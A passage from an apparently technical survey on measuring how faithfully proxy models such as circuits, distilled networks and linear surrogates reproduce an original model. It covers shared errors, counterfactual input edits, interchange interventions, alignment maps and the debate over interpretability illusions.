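where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to the noise gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a margin three times as large gives about 0.1%. In all 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had margins below $2\sigma$. The formula worked less well for language models acting as judges. For one of them it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, when in fact 37.6% did.

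A noisy copy can also make the same types of mistake as the original model. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) points out that when a close decision flips, the new answer is the one that had been in second place. The compressed AI agents in that paper made more errors than the originals, but almost none of a new kind. Making the same types of mistake is therefore weak evidence about a proxy unless the mistakes also fall on the same inputs.

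*Margin matching* helps distinguish fragility from a missing mechanism. For each input the original model gets wrong, the researcher finds one it gets right by about the same margin, then compares how often the proxy agrees with the original in each group. If the proxy differs from the original only by random noise that favors neither right nor wrong answers, matched successes and errors should be about equally likely to flip. If the gap in agreement disappears after matching, this suggests the errors were merely fragile. If the gap remains, the proxy probably lacks something that pushed the original towards its wrong answers.

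Zhang and colleagues matched inputs whose margins differed by no more than 0.1 logits and used each input only once. On a set of science questions, a circuit from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with the full model on 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among the correct answers with matching margins, agreement was 46.7%, so fragility could account for the whole gap. But on IOI, a gap remained for every circuit and every kind of ablation they tried.

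Matching is also limited because some errors have no partner. On a subtraction task, Zhang and colleagues could match only 20 of 56. Another problem is that a proxy that adds a small constant to the logit of every correct answer will correct narrow errors and leave narrow successes unchanged, so it will show a gap after matching even if the rest of its computation is intact. A useful control is to shift the proxy's logits by a constant in the opposite direction and count how many errors return. When Zhang and colleagues ran controls of this kind on IOI, a simple shift towards the wrong name did at least as well as some of their attempts to recover errors.

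### Accuracy and likeness to people

In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), Athreya and Malladi measured how far accuracy and similarity of errors can diverge, with people in place of the original model. They tested 45 vision models on Gestalt grouping, the way people perceive separate parts as a whole. In one task, the models chose among 16 names for each of 80 black silhouettes of objects, which ten people had named in an earlier experiment.

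The people were right 71.9% of the time, and the average error consistency ($\kappa$) between two of them was 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four reached that level of error consistency. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their $\kappa$ was just 0.38.

| System | Accuracy | Kappa with people | Gave people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
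| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 | 73.8% |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 | 71.3% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6, but its errors were much less like people's. The last column helps explain why. Opus gave people's most common answer more often than the correct one, which is possible only if it repeated some of their typical mistakes. Sonnet often gave the correct answer on inputs that most people got wrong.

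The samples are small, and for most of the 34 models the 95% interval for accuracy includes the human average, so the exact count could change with other images. The general separation is harder to attribute to chance because it appears across many models. Agreement between pairs of people also varied widely, with $\kappa$ ranging from 0.150 to 0.812 and averaging 0.489. Athreya and Malladi say that this kind of agreement does not imply a human-like mechanism, and they do not infer that the four best models see as people do.

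### Shared mistakes with different causes

Two systems can fail on the same inputs simply because those inputs are hard. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained versions of one image classifier that differed in architecture, training method, data order or random starting point. Whatever they changed, $\kappa$ with the basic version stayed around 0.7 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On such a test, Proxy A's $\kappa$ of 0.78 would be much less impressive than it looks against a baseline of 0.

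Meding and colleagues then compared 11 very different networks. Nearly all of them classified the same 46.0% of the images correctly and another 11.5% incorrectly. Without these two groups of images, $\kappa$ fell close to 0 for many pairs of networks. Some of the fall is automatic, because discarding images on which all networks agree removes only agreements. But the networks could still have agreed on the remaining images more than chance would predict, and often they did not.

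Some apparent errors are caused by mistakes in the answer key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 vision models on several benchmarks and found that, for the five most accurate, 42% to 48% of apparent errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. If a proxy and the original model both recognise what such an image shows, the comparison counts a shared correct answer as a shared error. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 language models chose the same option, which was marked wrong, on each of seven questions. On six of those, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a label is bad, though, so someone has to check the items. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) notes that models may share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way.

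Language models also share mistakes on correctly labeled questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. One possible reason is overlapping training data, since two networks can learn the same false claim from the same web pages and still retrieve it in different ways. Another is that some wrong options are more plausible than others.

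A baseline of random choice is too easy to beat. A better control is a model of similar accuracy that was not trained or selected to match the original. If proxy A shares 80 of the original's errors and the control shares 75, most of the overlap comes from the test or from common training. If the control shares only 15, the proxy's 80 is much stronger evidence of a matching mechanism.

Even within one network, the same kind of mistake can have different causes. Zhang and colleagues traced some of GPT-2 small's errors on IOI to two separate computations that lead to the same wrong name. In one, information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to", disturbed a signal that normally stops the model from choosing the repeated name. In the other, early processing of the correct name made that name harder for later attention heads to retrieve.

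## Comparing responses to changed inputs

Two systems might use different methods to label film reviews as positive or negative. One counts words such as "good" and "awful", and the other works out what each word applies to. Both label "The film was good" as positive, and both may mislabel the same sarcastic review, so these answers don't show that their methods differ. But if someone changes the sentence to "The film was not good", only the second system changes its answer, because the edit alters information that the first system doesn't use.

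*Counterfactual agreement* is the extent to which a proxy and the original model change their answers in the same way when a researcher edits an input. The researcher controls what changes in the input, so any change in either system's answer is a response to that edit.

### Measuring the response to an edit

The researcher starts with the mechanisms that might produce the original model's answers and looks for input edits that would affect those answers differently depending on the mechanism. The researcher then runs both systems on every input before and after the edit and compares the direction and size of the changes in their answers.

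For a yes-or-no task, let $\ell_M(x)$ be the log-odds of yes versus no that model $M$ gives on input $x$. If $x'$ is the edited input, the shift is

$$\Delta\ell_M = \ell_M(x) - \ell_M(x').$$

Two systems respond to a changed input in the same direction if their shifts have the same sign. When only the answers are available, the researcher can instead count how many answers flip, but those with a small margin flip more easily.

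In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) edited texts to test small, readable models of how a language model labels text as safe or unsafe. The only input to these proxies is which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in a text. For a majority of the edited texts, the proxy and the language model either both changed their label or both kept it. The significance of this agreement depends on how often each system changes its label.

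Suppose an original model and a proxy are both 90% accurate on 100 sentences, and a researcher adds "not" to each sentence. The original model changes its answer on 85 sentences and the proxy on 30, including 28 where both change.

| | Proxy flips | Proxy keeps its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flips | 28 | 57 | 85 |
| Original keeps its answer | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

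The original model and the proxy agree on whether to flip in 41 of 100 cases: both flip in 28 and neither flips in 13. If their flips were independent, they would agree in $0.85 \times 0.30 + 0.15 \times 0.70 = 36\%$ of cases, so $\kappa$ is only $(0.41 - 0.36)/(1 - 0.36) \approx 0.08$. The proxy reproduces about a third of the original model's flips, which their equal accuracy on the unedited sentences did not reveal.

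If "not" reverses the correct label of every sentence, accuracy on the edited sentences would also distinguish the proxy from the original model. The proxy would score at most 40%, and the original at least 75%. But this works only because the original responds to "not". If it mostly ignored the word, a proxy that handled negation correctly would score higher despite being a worse copy. Counterfactual agreement avoids this problem and doesn't require correct labels for the edited inputs.

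Scores for pairs of inputs need a chance baseline too. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) measures how often language models classify both the original and the edited version of a text correctly. This rate was always within 0.8 percentage points of the product of the two separate accuracies, so it added almost no information to them. On one set of reviews, for example, DeepSeek's accuracies were 95.5% and 92.0%, which multiply to 87.9%, and it got both versions right 87.7% of the time.

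### Choosing the edits

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) proposes that a good edit should be minimal and fluent. If an edit changes five things at once, nobody can tell which one the model responded to. MiCE searches for edits that change a given model's answer, which helps explain that model but can bias a comparison between it and a proxy. Edits chosen because they flip the original model's answer may depend on that model's peculiarities, in which case even a good proxy will seem unresponsive. It is safer to choose the edits before looking at either system's responses.

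Guesses about which edits matter are often wrong. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an investigator looked for the causes of odd behaviour in language models by editing prompts and measuring how often the behaviour occurred. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. The paper counts a claimed cause as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if by at most 15. All the false claims came from ideas the investigator had considered promising enough to test.

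Edits that don't change the original model's output belong in the comparison, because they shouldn't change the proxy's output either. If a test contained only edits that flip the original's output, a proxy that flipped its output after every edit would get a perfect score.

Another option is to use pairs of real inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes examples from tables of data and pairs each with others that differ in only a few columns. It warns that random word insertions and unrestricted rewriting by a language model often produce irrelevant or unrealistic text. If the new input differs too much from the original, predicting the model's answer also requires guessing what the model knows about the world. Real pairs avoid unrealistic inputs, but they limit the researcher to differences that occur in the data.

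### How an unnatural edit misleads

Researchers often test whether part of an input matters by removing it, but a sentence with missing words or an image with black squares may be unlike anything in the training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. A researcher who assumed that the label changed because useful information was removed would conclude that the classifier had relied on the irrelevant parts.

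Sridhar and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class $c$ on masked inputs, $P_{\text{masked}}(c)$, and on clean ones, $P_{\text{clean}}(c)$:

$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_c P_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{masked}}(c)}{P_{\text{clean}}(c)}.$$

If random masking does not favor any class, the result is 0. If it moves a model from equal numbers of "tumor" and "healthy" predictions to 20% "tumor" and 80% "healthy", the result is about 0.19.

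An edit that makes an image look strange can raise or lower counterfactual agreement between the original model and the proxy. If both models answer "healthy" whenever an image looks strange, their answers will change together for a reason unrelated to tumors. If only one does so, they will disagree even if they process ordinary scans in the same way. To check for this, researchers can make an equally strange edit to a part of the input that should not matter and see whether the answers still change.

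More realistic replacements, such as plausible image content in place of black squares, reduce the problem, as does training on incomplete inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports that text classifiers trained this way coped much better with missing words than ordinary classifiers did, for every replacement method tested. But retraining produces a different model from the one under study. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and fit a linear correction to its logits, which was often about as effective as remedies that require more computation.

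### A hundred models that agreed until the test changed

Researchers can compare systems on a set of inputs that differs systematically from the training data, instead of editing inputs one at a time. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* with 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, each trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

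On MNLI, the standard test for this task, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label on 93.1% of examples. Separately trained networks often disagree about as often as they err, which would be about 16% of the time here, so these copies were unusually alike.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses only words from that sentence. This usually works on MNLI, but it fails when the second sentence swaps the subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

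The copies performed fairly consistently in five of the six main categories of HANS. The large spread came from the sixth, in which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax, while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. A test on changed inputs has to include cases where such a difference in mechanism would change the answer.

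The same thing can happen to proxies, although none of these copies was a proxy for another. *Faithful to What?* describes a neural network that predicts house prices and a linear surrogate for it, both built from data on the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity to the network stayed stable in the highest-income tenth but fell sharply to 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth, where the network's behaviour was far from linear.

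### Simplified models of brackets and code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested proxies made by simplifying part of a transformer. They first trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least 10 positions earlier. The models appeared to learn a two-step method in which the first layer computes how deeply each position is nested and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

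Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention head in the second layer. An attention head compares a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at every available position, and gives the most weight to the positions whose keys match best. They tried three simplifications:

- *Dimensionality reduction* keeps only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries.
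- *Clustering* replaces each key or query with the centre of the nearest group of similar vectors.
- *One-hot attention* leaves the keys and queries alone but puts all the weight on the best match.

The first two depend on a sample of data, for which Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences. They then compared each simplified model with the original on new sequences. Some had a familiar pattern of opening and closing brackets but different bracket types. Others had unfamiliar patterns or deeper nesting.

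On familiar patterns, a version that kept only 4 of the 32 dimensions matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often gave a different answer. Versions simplified by clustering had the same problem. At greater depths, the original's accuracy was about 75%. Even a version with 8 dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

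The simplified versions preserved whether the depth was odd or even but lost some of the detail that distinguishes one depth from another. On unfamiliar patterns, they tended to attend to a position that was off by an even number of places. The odd-or-even distinction was enough for the familiar patterns, so testing on those could not reveal the missing detail.

One-hot attention matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. In some of the original's errors on deeper nesting, the correct bracket got the most weight, but other brackets got too much. One-hot attention removes this source of error. Someone who relied on this proxy would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting, whereas the other two proxies would lead them to underestimate it.

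Friedman and colleagues repeated the dimensionality reduction on four-layer transformers trained on Java functions to predict the next character, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

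The gap was largest for tasks that require a precise rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. This head appeared to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

These models were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might have larger effects. The problem also did not appear in every test. When a familiar verb in a synthetic command language appeared in new combinations, the simplified models matched the original as well as they had on ordinary inputs. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might remove some of the mismatches, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for new inputs and still account for little of the variation that these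 methods try to preserve.

### Agreement on answers and on shifts

The comparison of eleven language models by Chlenski and colleagues measures both kinds of agreement on the same questions. For a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, they define

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S,\, \ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\, \Delta\ell_T),$$

where $r^2$ is the squared correlation. Prediction fidelity, $F_{\text{pred}}$, compares the log-odds for whole prompts, and attribution fidelity, $F_{\text{attr}}$, compares the shifts caused by deleting one sentence at a time. Squaring discards the sign of the correlation, and correlation ignores scale. A surrogate whose shifts were always twice as large as the target's, or exactly opposite, would still score 1, so a researcher should also check the sign and the slope.

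On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the medians over all 55 pairs of models were 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for shifts. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall for shifts, since repeated runs put the ceiling at 0.91 or higher. Some of the 0.45 has little to do with what the sentences say, because the deletions included the question itself, and removing it moves most models away from whatever answer they gave. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled the shifts among sentences with the same role and position in prompts with the same answers, the median was still 0.175. For sentences from the passage alone, the median was 0.40 before shuffling and 0.02 after.

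The higher figure for predictions comes partly from pooling questions with different answers. Suppose two models each give average log-odds of +5 when the correct answer is yes and −5 when it is no, with independent scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 2. If half the questions have each answer, $r^2$ is $(25/29)^2 \approx 0.74$, even though the models' confidence is unrelated among questions with the same answer. Shifts are less affected because a constant that depends only on the answer cancels when one log-odds is subtracted from another.

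| BoolQ questions | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Within one answer class, prediction fidelity falls and attribution fidelity hardly changes. Among the questions in that class that both models answer correctly, attribution fidelity is higher than prediction fidelity, which reverses the order of the overall medians. Both models' log-odds are on the same side of zero for all these questions, so prediction fidelity reflects only differences in confidence, on which the models agree poorly. They agree better on which sentences support the answer. This comparison uses a selected set of questions, but it shows that "models agree on answers more than on reasons" is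 too simple a reading of the two overall medians.

Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing among surrogates, because pairs of models that scored higher on it usually had higher attribution fidelity too. Attribution fidelity also depends on what is deleted. When single words were deleted instead of sentences, its median was only 0.17.

Attention patterns gave a misleading impression of similarity. Among the five models whose internals Chlenski and colleagues could read, the median squared correlation between attention scores was 0.90. But one model's attention scores explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's shifts. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a sentence that favors yes and one that favors no can receive the same weight. Attention also shows only where a head reads from, and later computations determine how that information affects the answer. Attention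 predicted the size of a shift, regardless of direction, somewhat better ($r^2$ = 0.20), but part of this correlation came from the question, which had both the most attention and the largest effect.

A surrogate can be more informative about some prompts than others. Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, identified the passage sentence with the largest effect on GPT-4o in 82% of the prompts where Qwen's own answer depended most on a single sentence, and in 47% of the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have succeeded in 63% of the first group. Qwen was much less useful for explaining errors it did not share. Even in the first group, when one of the six closed or hosted models was wrong and Qwen was right, the same sentence had the largest effect on both models only 40% to 49% of the time.

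### Equal accuracy, unequal ease of flipping

Models with the same accuracy can also differ in how large a change it takes to flip their answers. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, compared pretrained networks that turn an image or text into a vector, each with a linear classifier on top. They moved each input's vector in small steps towards the second most likely class and recorded whether the answer changed within a fixed distance and number of steps.

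For each dataset, the comparison used the two networks with the closest accuracies. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their accuracies differed by about 1 percentage point and their flip rates by 65 points. On film reviews, BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but their flip rates differed by 19 points.

These gaps are hard to interpret because the same distance may be a large change for one network's vectors and a small one for another's. A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the network fixed and retraining only the classifier from different starting weights. With BERT on the film reviews, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places while the flip rate varied by up to 33 points. The classifiers had different boundaries between positive and negative, but this difference did not show up in their accuracy on the test reviews.

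Gemou and colleagues changed the vectors rather than the reviews or images, so a change that flips a model's answer may not correspond to any realistic input. Their results show that accuracy does not determine how close a model's answers are to changing, but they do not measure how the models would respond to edited reviews or images.

### Mechanisms that no edit can separate

Perfect counterfactual agreement on a set of edits is evidence only about edits of that kind. If a proxy and the original model respond the same way to 300 randomly chosen edits, the rate of disagreement on similar edits is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence, but the two could still respond differently to other kinds of edit. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, makes the related argument that many incompatible mechanisms can fit observed scientific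 data closely and still diverge under interventions or modest changes in conditions. More data of the same kind may not show which mechanism is right.

Even testing every possible input would not always show whether two systems use the same mechanism. Insertion sort and merge sort return the same result for every list, so any edit to the list changes both outputs in the same way, although the intermediate lists they store differ.

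A researcher can tell these programs apart only by examining or changing what they store. Doing so doesn't settle whether the difference matters if it never affects an answer.

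## Comparing the effects of interventions on internal states

Insertion sort and merge sort can produce different outputs if someone overwrites their stored values partway through. The same kind of test works on neural networks. *Intervention consistency* is the extent to which the same change to an internal quantity affects a proxy's output and the original model's output in the same way.

### Copying one value between two runs

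The usual way to make such a change is an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might follow, picks one intermediate quantity from it, and picks a place in the network that might hold that quantity. The test then has five steps:

1. Run the network on a *source* input and save the activations at the chosen place.
2. Run the network on a *base* input up to the same place.
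3. Overwrite the activations there with the saved ones.
4. Let the network finish the run and record its output.
5. Make the same replacement in the proposed algorithm and compare the two outputs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher suspects that it adds $a$ and $b$ first. To test this, the researcher copies the internal state thought to hold $a+b$ from a run on the source input (1, 6, 9) into a run on the base input (2, 3, 4). If the state does hold $a+b$, the copied value is 7 and the output should be 7 + 4 = 11. If it holds $b+c$ instead, the copied value is 15 and the output should be 2 + 15 = 17. Both kinds of network add perfectly, so the researcher can't tell them apart by accuracy.

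| What the chosen place holds | Copied value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 7 | 11 |
| $b+c$ | 15 | 17 |
| The whole sum | 16 | 16 |
| Nothing that later steps use | any | 9 |

An output of 16 is the correct answer for the source input. A researcher who only checked whether the patch changed the answer would count this output as a success, but it supports neither two-step algorithm.

The inputs also have to be ones for which the candidate algorithms give different outputs after the intervention. With (1, 6, 3) as the source, copying $a+b$ gives 7 + 4 = 11 and copying $b+c$ gives 2 + 9 = 11, so this pair of inputs can't show which sum the network computes.

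### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

A single match could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if each intervention on the algorithm has a corresponding intervention on the network that always has a matching effect. Researchers usually test a weaker version of this condition that covers only values copied from actual runs.

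*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without any indication of where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter definition therefore assigns each variable a separate, non-overlapping part of the network.

These parts can also be combinations of neurons. Let $s=a+b$, and suppose one neuron stores $0.6s+0.8c$ and another stores $0.8s-0.6c$. With the same base (2, 3, 4) and source (1, 6, 9), copying the first neuron gives an output of 16.28 and copying the second gives 8.72. Neither is 11, although the network does represent $a+b$ separately from $c$. The sum lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the space of the two neurons, and copying only the component in that direction gives 11.

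An *alignment map* $\phi$ is an invertible function that rewrites the network's activation vector $h$ as a list of numbers $\phi(h)$, in which each of the algorithm's variables has its own block. To copy a variable, the researcher computes $\phi(h_{\text{base}})$ and $\phi(h_{\text{source}})$, replaces that variable's block in the first list with the one from the second, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into activations.

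*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{interventions where network and algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{all interventions tested}}.$$

This score needs a baseline too. If the network solves the task and the algorithm predicts a changed answer for half of the interventions, patching a place that the network never uses will score 50%.

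*Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS) is a method for learning the map. It fixes the size of each block and then adjusts a rotation of the activation space by gradient descent until the patched network gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a variable that takes up a single direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

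DAS can find directions like (0.6, 0.8) that a neuron-by-neuron search would miss. Some researchers use the directions it finds as a reference for judging probes.

### Applying the test to a proxy

To compare a proxy with an original model, a researcher makes the same interchange intervention in both and compares the outputs. Suppose both models add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, but the original first computes $a+b$ and the proxy first computes $b+c$. Without an intervention, they agree on every sum. But if the researcher copies the result of each model's first addition from a run on one input into a run on another, their outputs can differ. For example, the original might give 11 and the proxy 17.

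Comparing the effects of interventions is easiest when the proxy is a circuit, because its components are also components of the original model. A distilled student has its own layers and neurons, so the researcher has to find the quantity to intervene on in each network separately. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks through simpler causal models they can share, and notes that several alignment maps can be valid between the same network and the same simpler model.

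High IIA for both networks, like high accuracy, guarantees only limited agreement between them. A good proxy should also differ from the algorithm where the original does, so it is worth comparing the two networks' patched outputs directly as well as scoring each against the algorithm.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction places no limit on how complicated an alignment map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

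- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation vector in that layer leads to that answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
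- The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions requires the network to follow the algorithm. To build the map, the proof first rewrites the activations from ordinary runs so that every number in the new list identifies the whole state. Copying a block from another run then usually creates a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map can send these combinations anywhere as long as it stays invertible, so the proof sends each one to an unused activation vector from which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

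In the addition example, such a map could make a network that forms $b+c$ appear to form $a+b$. After the swap, one number in the list identifies the source (1, 6, 9) and another identifies the base (2, 3, 4). The map sends this combination to a state from which the network outputs 11. Whoever built the map worked out 7 + 4 in advance, so the network never computed it.

Such a map would need complete information about the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting. The proof shows that the map exists but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, so they also ran experiments.

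In the first experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to distinguish cases where both pairs matched or neither did from cases where only one did. It was over 99% accurate. With linear maps of the kind DAS uses, IIA for two proposed algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With a flexible non-linear map, this pattern disappeared and IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. The most flexible map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, on a task with only two possible answers.

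The flexible maps did not fit a third algorithm, which stores a copy of the first vector. IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the flexible map scored over 99% on those 1,000 examples. The map could memorise a small set but did not have the capacity to fit the large one.

The second experiment tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification (IOI). The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Only the two largest of the four model sizes tested (160 million and 410 million parameters) learned the task. Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect even when the models had random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task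 around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map had near-perfect IIA before and throughout training.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but these results show that a flexible map can reach near-perfect IIA even when the network has learned nothing. The map has millions of chances during training to learn how to produce the right answers, and IIA does not distinguish what the map learned from what the network had already computed.

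### How flexible a map may be

Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose mechanism they knew. The task was "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is logically the same as "B and (A or C)". They trained one network to compute the first form and another to compute the second. For the first network, linear maps gave almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the correct algorithm and about 75% for the other. For the second, the wrong algorithm scored about 65%. With non-linear maps, the difference between the right and wrong algorithms almost disappeared in both networks.

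This is good evidence for preferring linear maps on small networks like these, but it doesn't prove that larger networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. It also described small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. A linear map could miss a variable that such a network uses.

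Linear maps can also appear to find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was greater with maps that combined a rotation with a further linear step, but rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility.

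Researchers have no agreed way to weigh a map's flexibility against its IIA. Sutter and colleagues noticed that IIA followed the language model's own progress on IOI more closely with linear maps than with flexible ones, which fits the idea that the model represents the variable linearly, but they say they cannot formalize this intuition. For now, anyone reporting IIA should also report the type of map, because the same score means much less when the map is flexible.

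### Changing the output through an inactive pathway

Even a patch along a single direction can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply returns its input $x$. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

The first unit is *disconnected*, because its value changes with the input but never affects the output. The second is *dormant*, because it is always 0 in ordinary runs but would affect the output if it took another value. The third carries the input to the output.

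Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the base state to (3, 2, 1). The output is $2\cdot2 + 1 = 5$, which is what a successful transfer of the input would produce, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch activated the dormant unit based on the difference between the two inputs in the disconnected unit.

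Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. A few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that depends on which of the two names is repeated, and attention heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups, but earlier work had found that it contributes very little.

They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP layer and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above that the model tends to favor the wrong one.

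| What they copied | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying only the activation along the direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, but copying the MLP's whole activation removed none. Most of the effect also vanished when Makelov and colleagues left out the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. For the second check on that direction, they left out the part that cannot affect where three of the later name-choosing heads attend.

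Memorised names don't explain the result, since the test prompts used different names, objects, places and templates from the training prompts. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. An MLP layer has more hidden units than outputs (3,072 against 768 in GPT-2 small), so its hidden activations can vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the layer's output.

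### Whether such patches are illusions

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They use the three-unit network to argue that the definition of an illusion also covers sound explanations.

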